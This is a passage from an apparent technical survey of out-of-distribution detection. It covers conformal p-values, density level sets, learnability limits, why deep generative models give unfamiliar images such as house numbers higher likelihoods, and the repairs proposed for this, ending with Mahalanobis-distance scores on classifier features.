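An engineer rarely knows which ρ to choose, but usually knows how many false alarms are tolerable. A threshold at a percentile of held-out scores gives roughly the chosen rate, and a small correction turns this into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the corrected method. With n held-out inputs, it gives a new input x the p-value

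(1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least u(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 held-out inputs and two of them score at least as high as the new input. The new input's p-value is then 3/100, so a detector that flags p-values up to 0.05 raises an alarm. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the other 99 and there are no ties, each of the 100 possible ranks is equally likely, so the chance that it ranks in the top five and triggers a false alarm is exactly 5%.

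This argument holds however the score is computed, provided two conditions are met. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states them: the held-out inputs must not be used to train the score, and they must be exchangeable with the new input, meaning that every order of the 100 inputs is equally probable. If the score also ranks inputs in the same order as the density does, the p-value estimates the share of the training distribution whose density is no higher than the density at x.

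The same argument applies to useless scores. If u is a random number, the detector flags the guaranteed 5% of in-domain inputs and also 5% of OOD inputs. If u ranks the OOD inputs as the most typical, the detector flags none of them.

Experiments by Bates and colleagues show how much the score matters. They used an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest, on seven benchmark data sets where one in ten test inputs was an outlier. They set the cut-off with a standard correction for multiple tests, so that on average at most 20% of alarms would be false. This guarantee differs from a fixed false-alarm rate per input.

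| Data set | False alarms among alarms | Outliers caught | Outliers caught with stricter p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The guarantee held on all seven, apart from sampling error, but the share of outliers caught ranged from nothing to almost everything.

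The guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out sets, but an engineer has just one. With 99 held-out inputs and a nominal rate of 5%, the actual long-run rate for a given set is typically between about 3% and 7%. With 1,000, it is typically between 4.3% and 5.7%. The stricter p-values in the last column use an adjustment by Bates and colleagues that makes them valid for at least 90% of held-out sets. On the digits data, this adjustment reduced the share of outliers caught from 42% to 10%.

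Pooling the p-values of many new inputs to test whether the batch contains anything unusual requires more care, because they all depend on the same held-out set. An unlucky set distorts them together. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way to combine independent p-values, raises too many false alarms in this setting. When both sets are large and the batch is three times the size of the held-out set, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%.

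### Which outliers a level set is good for

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate flags the inputs with the highest ratio p<sub>out</sub>(x) / p(x), where p<sub>out</sub> is the density of the OOD inputs. If p<sub>out</sub> is constant, the ratio depends only on p(x), and flagging the inputs with the lowest density is optimal. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, conclude that using a level set of p to detect novelties amounts to assuming that they are uniformly distributed. If they are far from uniform and overlap with the training distribution, a level set can perform arbitrarily badly.

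Suppose a timer at Old Faithful gets stuck and records every eruption as 4 minutes long. The density at 4 minutes is high, so a level-set detector accepts every faulty reading. The ratio p<sub>out</sub>/p would expose the fault, but computing it seems to require examples of faulty readings.

Scott and Blanchard show that unlabelled readings are enough. If a share π of the inputs the detector meets in use are OOD, the density of all these inputs divided by p(x) is

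(1 − π) + π · p<sub>out</sub>(x) / p(x)

For any π above zero, this is a strictly increasing function of the ratio we want, so it ranks inputs in the same order. A classifier trained to distinguish the original readings from the new, unlabelled ones will therefore detect the pile-up at 4 minutes, even if we don't know π or which readings are faulty. The method works less well as π gets smaller, and it requires the ordinary readings to follow the same distribution as before. If π is zero, the two distributions are identical and the classifier's decisions can be arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard guard against this by mixing a few uniform draws into the unlabelled data.

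With the general reduction of Steinwart and colleagues, the user chooses the reference distribution, and that choice is part of the definition of an anomaly. It also determines what low density means, since density values depend on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. A uniform reference works poorly for photographs. Uniformly random pixel values look like television static, and a classifier can separate static from photographs of cats and dogs just by checking whether neighbouring pixels are similar, without learning to reject a photograph of a screwdriver. Using photographs of other objects as the reference would help with the screwdriver, but it requires guessing which OOD inputs will turn up.

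Finding a level set, like estimating a density, can take more and more data as the dimension grows. In *Density Level Detection is Classification*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel bound the excess error of their SVM at a rate that depends on how the density behaves near ρ. If the density crosses ρ at a steady slope and the reference is uniform, the bound is roughly proportional to n^(−2/(d+4)) for two or more dimensions. Halving the bound then takes 128 times as many examples in ten dimensions and 2^1538 times as many in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

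This is only an upper bound, and the SVM may do better. But Menon and Williamson cite a 1997 result by Tsybakov that, without smoothness assumptions, the minimax rate for level sets also depends exponentially on the dimension. Roughly, this is because the border of a region in ten dimensions is a nine-dimensional surface, which divides into about a billion patches of side 0.1. If the border can bend independently in each patch, locating it requires examples near every one.

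### What in-domain data cannot teach

Unlimited in-domain data would remove the difficulty of estimation, but it still wouldn't show where the OOD inputs lie. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, proves that no algorithm that sees only in-domain examples can approach the lowest possible error for every pair of in-domain and OOD distributions. Where the two distributions overlap, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be learned from the training data. The paper also proves that learning can be impossible without overlap, under conditions that include a limit on the detector's complexity. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) again proves impossibility theorems, in a version of the theory that fits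 commonly used evaluation metrics.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* strengthens the result for distributions that don't overlap. Detection remains impossible in general, even with no limit on the detector's complexity and even if the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distributions. If a share α of the inputs are OOD, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions. With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 0.09, while a detector that never flags an input has an error of 0.10.

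Suppose the in-domain inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every OOD input is the same number in that interval. A random in-domain input has probability zero of equaling that number, so a perfect detector exists in principle. But the number cannot be learned from any training set, and without knowing it, a detector guaranteed to catch it has to reject every input.

Learning becomes possible under additional assumptions, such as that every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from the region that holds the in-domain inputs. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example, since no OOD input can be that close. This detector uses the nearest-neighbour distance with τ as the threshold. It catches every OOD input, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill the in-domain region. If the region's diameter has a known limit, a single limit on the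 number of examples needed holds for all the distributions in question, but the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension.

Assuming a smooth density can replace assuming a gap, provided the two distributions still don't overlap. If the OOD density is smooth, it must be low near the in-domain region, so accepting small balls around the training examples lets few OOD inputs through. If the in-domain density is smooth instead, the paper's algorithm estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is high enough. Density estimation is therefore one of several valid methods, and which one applies depends on the assumptions.

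Whether a gap exists depends on the space in which we measure distance. In pixel space, two pictures of the same dog can be further apart than a picture of the dog and a picture of a screwdriver. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* notes that the gap often appears in the features of a suitably trained network.

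## When neural networks learned densities and unfamiliar images scored higher

In 1994, Bishop advised distrusting inputs whose estimated density is low, but this long seemed impractical for photographs. By 2018, several kinds of neural network could generate realistic small images and compute a density for any image. Researchers tested the advice on raw pixels and found that some plainly unfamiliar images had a higher density than the training data.

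### Three ways to compute a likelihood

The likelihood of an image is the density that a model assigns to it or, if pixel values are whole numbers, the probability. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the image's d numbers in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x<sub>1</sub>) · p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) · … · p(x<sub>d</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>d−1</sub>)

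A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each image as generated from a hidden code z, which follows a simple distribution. A network turns z into a distribution over images, and the likelihood of an image x is the average of p(x | z) over all codes, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, for example with a lower bound.

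A normalising flow is an invertible function f that turns an image into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the vectors for the training images resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The likelihood is

log p(x) = log p<sub>Z</sub>(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p<sub>Z</sub> is the normal density. The second term, often called the volume term, is the logarithm of the factor by which f expands a small region around x. If f(x) = 2x in one dimension, an interval of length 0.1 becomes one of length 0.2 with the same probability, so the density over x is twice the density over z.

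Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images, or a bound on it. A density must integrate to 1, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere, and one would expect unfamiliar images to receive lower density. Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, −log<sub>2</sub> p(x) / d, where d is the number of dimensions and a lower value means a higher likelihood.

### House numbers above photographs

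Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles. They computed likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for images of the same size from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

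The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher, so a few odd images did not cause the reversal. PixelCNN and a VAE produced it too, and it also appeared with other pairs of data sets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) rated handwritten digits (MNIST) as more likely than new clothing, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958. Models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet also rated SVHN's house numbers as more likely than images like those they were trained on. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 higher. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the reversals for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

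Nalisnick and colleagues checked several possible causes. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing. A version of Glow with the same volume term for every image still scored house numbers higher, so the volume term could not fully explain the result, even though the other term ranked house numbers slightly below photographs, as it should.

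For that version, they could explain the result by approximating the log-likelihood with a quadratic function around the mean image. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN's pixel values vary less in all three colour channels, so they say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The log-density curves downwards away from the mean, so images closer to it score higher, whatever the model's parameters. Making images greyer, which moves their pixels towards the middle of the range, raised the likelihood of both data sets. Images of a single colour scored highest, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

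### High density where no samples land

A distribution that sits inside another causes the same problem even when the density is known exactly. For the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 below its value at the centre. Since r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, a typical sample has a log-density 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the centre. This difference varies by only about 39 nats from sample to sample.

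Points drawn from a normal distribution with half the spread have an average r² of 768. Their average log density is therefore only 384 nats below the value at the centre, and 1,152 nats above the average for the real data. A detector that flags low density would rank practically every one of them as more typical than every real sample, for an AUROC of 0.

Real samples still almost never fall in that region. A typical sample lies about 55 from the centre, while the narrow points lie about 28 from it. The density is about 10^500 times higher at the smaller radius, but a ball of half the radius has only 1/2^3072, or about 10^−925, of the volume. Because probability is density times volume, the chance that a real sample lands that close to the centre is below 10^−424.

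In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found the same effect on real images without a neural network. They fitted a single multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and flagged images with low density. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.02, even worse than the 0.16 they got from PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), so the effect is not specific to deep networks.

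The thin shell at radius 55 is the normal distribution's typical set. In general, the typical set consists of the inputs for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where the entropy H is the average of −log p over the distribution and ε is a small tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the house numbers have high density but fall outside the model's typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like them. A model's own samples provide further evidence. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated pictures notably lower likelihoods than it gave OOD images.

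### Simple images and predictable pixels

Many regions can have high density but no samples, so this doesn't explain why images of house numbers fall in one of them. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to the images' simplicity. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by characters, digits and clothing on black backgrounds, while random noise had the lowest. When Serrà and colleagues averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, its likelihood rose with each step.

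They measured complexity by the size of an image's losslessly compressed file. Across data sets, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The file size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the neural network does.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the effect to the flow's coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the image's numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the others. Larger scales increase the volume term, but they also push z away from the centre, which lowers the density of z. The layer can avoid this reduction if the shift first brings the numbers close to zero, which requires predicting them accurately. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the pixels a layer changes are easy to predict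 from those it leaves unchanged.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, in house numbers as well as in photographs of dogs, and pixels are easiest to predict in large patches of one colour. A flow trained only on clothing accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. Kirichenko and colleagues then made the layers predict one half of the image from the other, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use. The first layer stored information about one half in the other half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the missing half, for digits as well as clothing.

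Limiting the capacity of the networks inside the layers made this kind of copying harder. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits, but a similar flow trained on faces still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when it is trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. Ordinary training doesn't require this separation, because its objective depends only on the density at the training images. They also prove that any bounded density can be changed to be arbitrarily high at any finite set of other images while keeping its values at the training images.

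### An error in the model or a fact about the data

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation as an account of the data. That explanation implies that house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, but the three researchers would not expect even infinitely many draws from that distribution to include one. If they are right, the true density at a house number is zero, flagging inputs with low true density would work perfectly, and the learned density is wrong.

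They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because the set's members have about 75% heads. Replacing any one member with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. So the fact that the typical set is small and holds nearly all the probability is no reason to call the all-heads sequence anomalous.

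A model can fit in-domain images well and still assign higher probability to unfamiliar ones, such as pictures of house numbers. Suppose there are a million equally probable in-domain images and 100 OOD images. If a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability from the in-domain images to the OOD images and splits it equally among them, each OOD image becomes slightly more probable than any in-domain image. The average negative log-likelihood on in-domain data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156.

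We can make a similar estimate for house numbers from the published figures for Glow. A Glow model trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension, or 6,319 bits per image. If we treat house-number images as equally probable, there are at most about 2^6,319 of them. The CIFAR-10 model assigns each a probability of about 2^−7,339, so their total probability is about 2^−1,020, or 10^−307. The model would practically never generate a house number, and removing this probability would not measurably improve its likelihood on photographs. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues lowered the likelihood of OOD images in PixelCNN++ without reducing the likelihood of in-domain ones.

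Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point to a standard identity. If images come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P<sub>θ</sub> is

−KL(Q ‖ P<sub>θ</sub>) − H(Q)

The first term measures how badly the model fits Q, and the second is the entropy of Q. For the house numbers, the 2.389 bits per dimension consist of at most 2.057 bits of entropy and at least 0.332 bits of misfit. The model fits house numbers badly, but their low entropy more than offsets this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would have an infinite misfit if the two distributions didn't overlap, so the finite values suggest that model error is part of the problem.

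Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true distributions overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore built a case where the true density was approximately known, by treating a VAE as the true distribution and training other models on 80,000 images sampled from it. As outliers, they used images generated after setting half of the VAE's code to zero, which tend to have a higher density under the VAE than ordinary samples do. An energy-based model, a type that sometimes gives OOD images lower likelihoods, underestimated this difference, which suggests that a model can look better at detection because its density is wrong.

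Zhang and colleagues took a trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The imperfect copy distinguished celebrity faces from the first model's samples with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. Model error probably explains much of why unfamiliar images originally scored higher, but a more accurate density doesn't guarantee better detection.

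### A change of coordinates can reorder densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that applies even in one dimension. The density of Old Faithful's eruption times was about 0.50 per minute at 4 minutes and 0.075 at 3 minutes. Suppose a recorder stores the times on a scale that compresses those near 3 minutes tenfold and leaves those near 4 minutes unchanged. The recorded values near 3 minutes are ten times as close together, so their density rises to 0.75, and a 3-minute eruption looks more typical than a 4-minute one. The change loses no information, since anyone can convert the values back.

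For an invertible change of coordinates f, the general rule is

p<sub>new</sub>(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

which is the same formula that flows use. If we replace each eruption time by its percentile, the density becomes 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any eruption. A similar map exists for many distributions in higher dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere, one can choose almost any positive score s(x) and find coordinates in which the density at every input equals that score. It is enough to stretch a single coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x).

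Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance does not help. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap an ordinary input with an outlier by rotating the points within a small region, while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A representation in which the data follow a standard normal distribution can therefore place ordinary inputs far from the centre and outliers near it.

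Ordinary pixel values can mislead in the same way. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of mostly black pixels with a few white ones. Most people would call the white pixels the outliers, but they fell in a small range of colour values and the black ones in a range a thousand times larger, which made the two densities equal. Both density-based methods flagged a particular dark grey instead of white.

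Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can give a positive density to an input whose density is zero. That is correct, but it only helps if OOD inputs have zero density. Le Lan and Dinh note that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density of an image distribution positive everywhere, and that deep density models spread probability over the whole input space. For these models, calling low-density images anomalous assumes that pixel values are the right coordinates. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor.

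### Typicality tests

The first repair still uses the likelihood but flags values that are too high as well as too low. The test by Nalisnick and colleagues averages −log p over a batch of new images and compares the result with the average for the training images. A batch counts as OOD if the difference exceeds a threshold set on held-out data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and all batches of ten, while it flagged about 1% of in-domain batches. But it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each, because CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 in style. With Glow trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images overlapped almost perfectly, so the test could not separate them. The test also requires all images in a batch to come from the same source, which a classifier that receives one image at a time can't assume.

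Any test that uses only the density value will miss some atypical inputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues draw points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and move each one onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The density values have the same distribution as before, so the test does no better than chance at telling a single moved point from an original one, even though the moved points all lie on one line.

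Wang and colleagues designed a test that uses more of the image. A model predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones, and the test checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, which they should not be for in-domain images. This table gives AUROCs from their comparison of this test with three others on single images, using an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses only CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10.

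| What the test flags | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood far from the in-domain median | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Low likelihood relative to an image compressor | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Correlated prediction errors | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The repairs reverse the result on SVHN, but they stay close to chance when the images differ mainly in what they show. The correlation test did better on such images when used with a VAE, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84. A version of the test that used only linear predictions reached 0.95 on SVHN, which suggests that this common benchmark mostly measures differences in texture. A high AUROC on it is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice an unfamiliar object.

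### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

The third row of the table divides the likelihood by that of a reference model. This resembles the reference distribution of Steinwart and colleagues, except that the reference here is far from uniform. Serrà and colleagues use a lossless image compressor. If it stores x in L(x) bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −(1/d) log<sub>2</sub> p(x) − L(x)

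An image is suspicious if encoding it takes many bits under the trained model compared with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.0. Subtracting the compressor's count from the model's gives the photograph a score of −1.0 and the house number 0.4, so the house number now ranks as less typical.

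With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 and on single-colour images from 0.024 to 1.000. On CIFAR-100 it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. Part of that 0.736 reflects the difference between seen and unseen images, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with training images. Even new CIFAR-10 images got an AUROC of 0.618 this way, instead of the ideal 0.5. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.535.

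Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe two other reference models, one trained on randomly perturbed copies of the training images and the other on millions of unrelated images. They argue that ratios work because the entropy H(Q) appears in the average log-likelihood under both models, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Simple images then no longer have an advantage merely because they are simple.

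A ratio still relies on a guess about the OOD images, because the best reference would be their own distribution. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with synthetic images, the outliers were slightly more complex than the in-domain images. The complexity correction, which assumes the opposite, failed completely with an autoregressive model.

Other repairs treat the density itself as uncertain. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a network's density far from its training data deserves no more trust than a classifier's predictions there. *WAIC, but Why?* trains several density models and scores each input by the mean of their log-likelihoods minus the variance, so disagreement among the models makes an input look less typical. The method did well in its original experiments, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce that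 performance.

### Local dimension and diffusion models

Kamkari and colleagues try to measure the missing volume using an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the image can change while the model's density stays high. A detailed photograph has many more such directions than a single-colour image.

The explanation uses two clusters in three-dimensional space. The main cluster is a flat sheet with a spread of σ in two directions and ε in the third. The other is a needle with a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds a tiny share δ of the probability. The density at the centre of the needle is about δσ/ε times that of the sheet. With σ = 1, δ = 10^−6 and ε = 10^−9, the needle is a thousand times denser, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

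Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. The detector computes the dimension from the trained flow or diffusion model itself, so it needs no second model. It matched or exceeded the best previous results for the same underlying models.

Diffusion models still need such repairs. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gives SVHN the higher likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects these likelihoods too. It corrected for this with a ratio and got results comparable to the best methods based on generative models. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied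 the typicality test to single images and reported significant gains. Its OOD data included SVHN and constant images.

Results from 2026 are better but still uneven. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) again finds higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, and tests whether an image's hidden code looks like a draw from the expected distribution. Its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as training data is 0.946 on SVHN but 0.671 on celebrity faces. An older score in the same comparison reaches 0.782 on SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.077 with a model trained on faces. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the earlier repairs for reducing everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from many parts of the model, but it tests batches of inputs, not single ones.

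The reversal seems to depend heavily on using pixels as input. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows trained on tables of measurements gave in-domain data the higher likelihood, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the problem is rare in such data. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on 3,072 pixel values. With CelebA or SVHN as training data, the AUROC was close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, it was 0.73, which is well above the results for raw pixels but far from reliable.

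*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* also reports better detection with a diffusion model trained on features. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a density model on features instead of pixels to test whether working in pixel space had caused the earlier failures. But a model that fits the density of the features better does not always detect atypical inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a worse fit to the features improved detection.

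## Measuring distance in a classifier's features, from 2018

A density model trained on pixels has to model everything in a photograph, and its likelihood depends heavily on smooth patches of colour that have little to do with the object shown. A classifier's features depend more on the object. The final layer of a network trained on cats and dogs can only separate the two with a flat boundary, so training pushes the earlier layers to map most dogs to one region and most cats to another, even when photos of the same animal have little in common at the pixel level. Distance in feature space can then reflect what a picture shows, although the network may also map a screwdriver into the dogs' region, a problem called feature collapse.

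A ResNet-50 already computes its 2,048 features for every input, so a detector that uses them needs no second network and no retraining.

### What the class probabilities leave out

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the features of each class as a normal distribution. Each class c has its own mean μ<sub>c</sub>, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. If class c makes up a share π<sub>c</sub> of the data, an input with features z has

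log(π<sub>c</sub> · p(z | c)) = w<sub>c</sub> · z + b<sub>c</sub> − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

where w<sub>c</sub> = Σ⁻¹μ<sub>c</sub> and b<sub>c</sub> does not depend on z. The last two terms are the same for every class, so they cancel when we convert these values into class probabilities. What remains is a linear function of the features for each class, which is exactly the form of a standard classifier's final layer. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect roughly normal features in a trained classifier. It is only a hint, because features with other distributions can lead to the same kind of final layer.

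The cancellation also means that class probabilities can miss an unfamiliar input. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a picture of a dog has a squared distance of 1 from the dog mean and 11 from the cat mean, measured in units of the data's spread. The difference of 10 gives "dog" a probability of 0.993. A picture of a screwdriver with squared distances of 101 and 111 gets the same probability of "dog", although it is about ten times as far from the nearest mean.

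### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee and colleagues used that distance as the score:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features z.
2. Average the features of each class c to get the class mean μ<sub>c</sub>.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, M<sub>c</sub>(z) = (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ<sub>c</sub>).
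5. Take the smallest of these as the score, u(x) = min<sub>c</sub> M<sub>c</sub>(z).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by the data's spread. Suppose a single class has its mean at (0, 0) and the covariance matrix diag(4, 1), so the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The point (4, 0) is 4 units from the mean, and (0, 3) is 3 units away. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4²/4 = 4 for the first point and 3²/1 = 9 for the second. The first point is two standard deviations from the mean and the second is three, so (4, 0) is more typical.

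For one normal distribution in d dimensions, this distance ranks points exactly as the density does, because

log p(z) = −½ M(z) − ½ log((2π)^d det Σ)

and the second term is the same for every z. In the example, the density at (4, 0) is e^2.5, or about 12, times the density at (0, 3).

With several classes, the score and the density no longer match exactly, because the density adds up the contributions of all classes while the score uses only the nearest one. Suppose two equally common classes on a line have means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The point 0 has a squared distance of 1 from both means, and the point 1.9 has a squared distance of 0.81 from the nearer one. The score therefore ranks 0 as less typical, but the density is higher at 0 (0.24, compared with 0.14 at 1.9) because both classes contribute there. This reversal can happen only when two scores differ by less than 2 log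 C, where C is the number of equally common classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that is about 14. With 2,048 normally distributed features, squared distances to the correct mean vary by about 64 from image to image, so the effect is small.

Giving each class its own covariance matrix Σ<sub>c</sub> causes a larger mismatch, because det Σ<sub>c</sub> then differs between classes. For example, a point one standard deviation from the mean of a wide class (standard deviation 10) has a smaller distance than a point two standard deviations from the mean of a narrow class (standard deviation 1), but it also has a lower density under its class, 0.024 compared with 0.054. Adding log det Σ<sub>c</sub> to the squared distance corrects this. Separate matrices also need far more data. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, too few to span 2,048 dimensions, so no class's matrix would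 have an inverse.

To check their assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as with the network's own outputs. They then tested how well scores from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the highest class probability. Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 on the same pair of datasets.

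Two additions raised the AUROC to 0.991. One slightly changes the pixels of each image to reduce its distance before scoring it, and the other combines distances from several layers. Both need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from the same OOD data set they tested on. When they tuned on deliberately perturbed in-domain images instead, the AUROC of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.984 to 0.844 on SVHN. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), researchers have since switched to only the features just before the final layer.

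### Near-OOD inputs and the relative distance

House numbers look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, which makes them far-OOD. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are similar in style but show other classes. The AUROC was only 0.75. To find out why, they split the squared distance into its contributions along the eigenvectors of Σ:

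M(z) = Σ<sub>j</sub> l<sub>j</sub>² / λ<sub>j</sub>

Here l<sub>j</sub> is the deviation from the mean along the j-th eigenvector and λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance in that direction. The OOD images were clearly further from the mean in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the other directions, but these contributed a large part of the sum and obscured the difference.

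Their correction fits one more normal distribution to all training features, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the squared distance to its mean, M<sub>0</sub>:

u(x) = min<sub>c</sub> M<sub>c</sub>(z) − M<sub>0</sub>(z)

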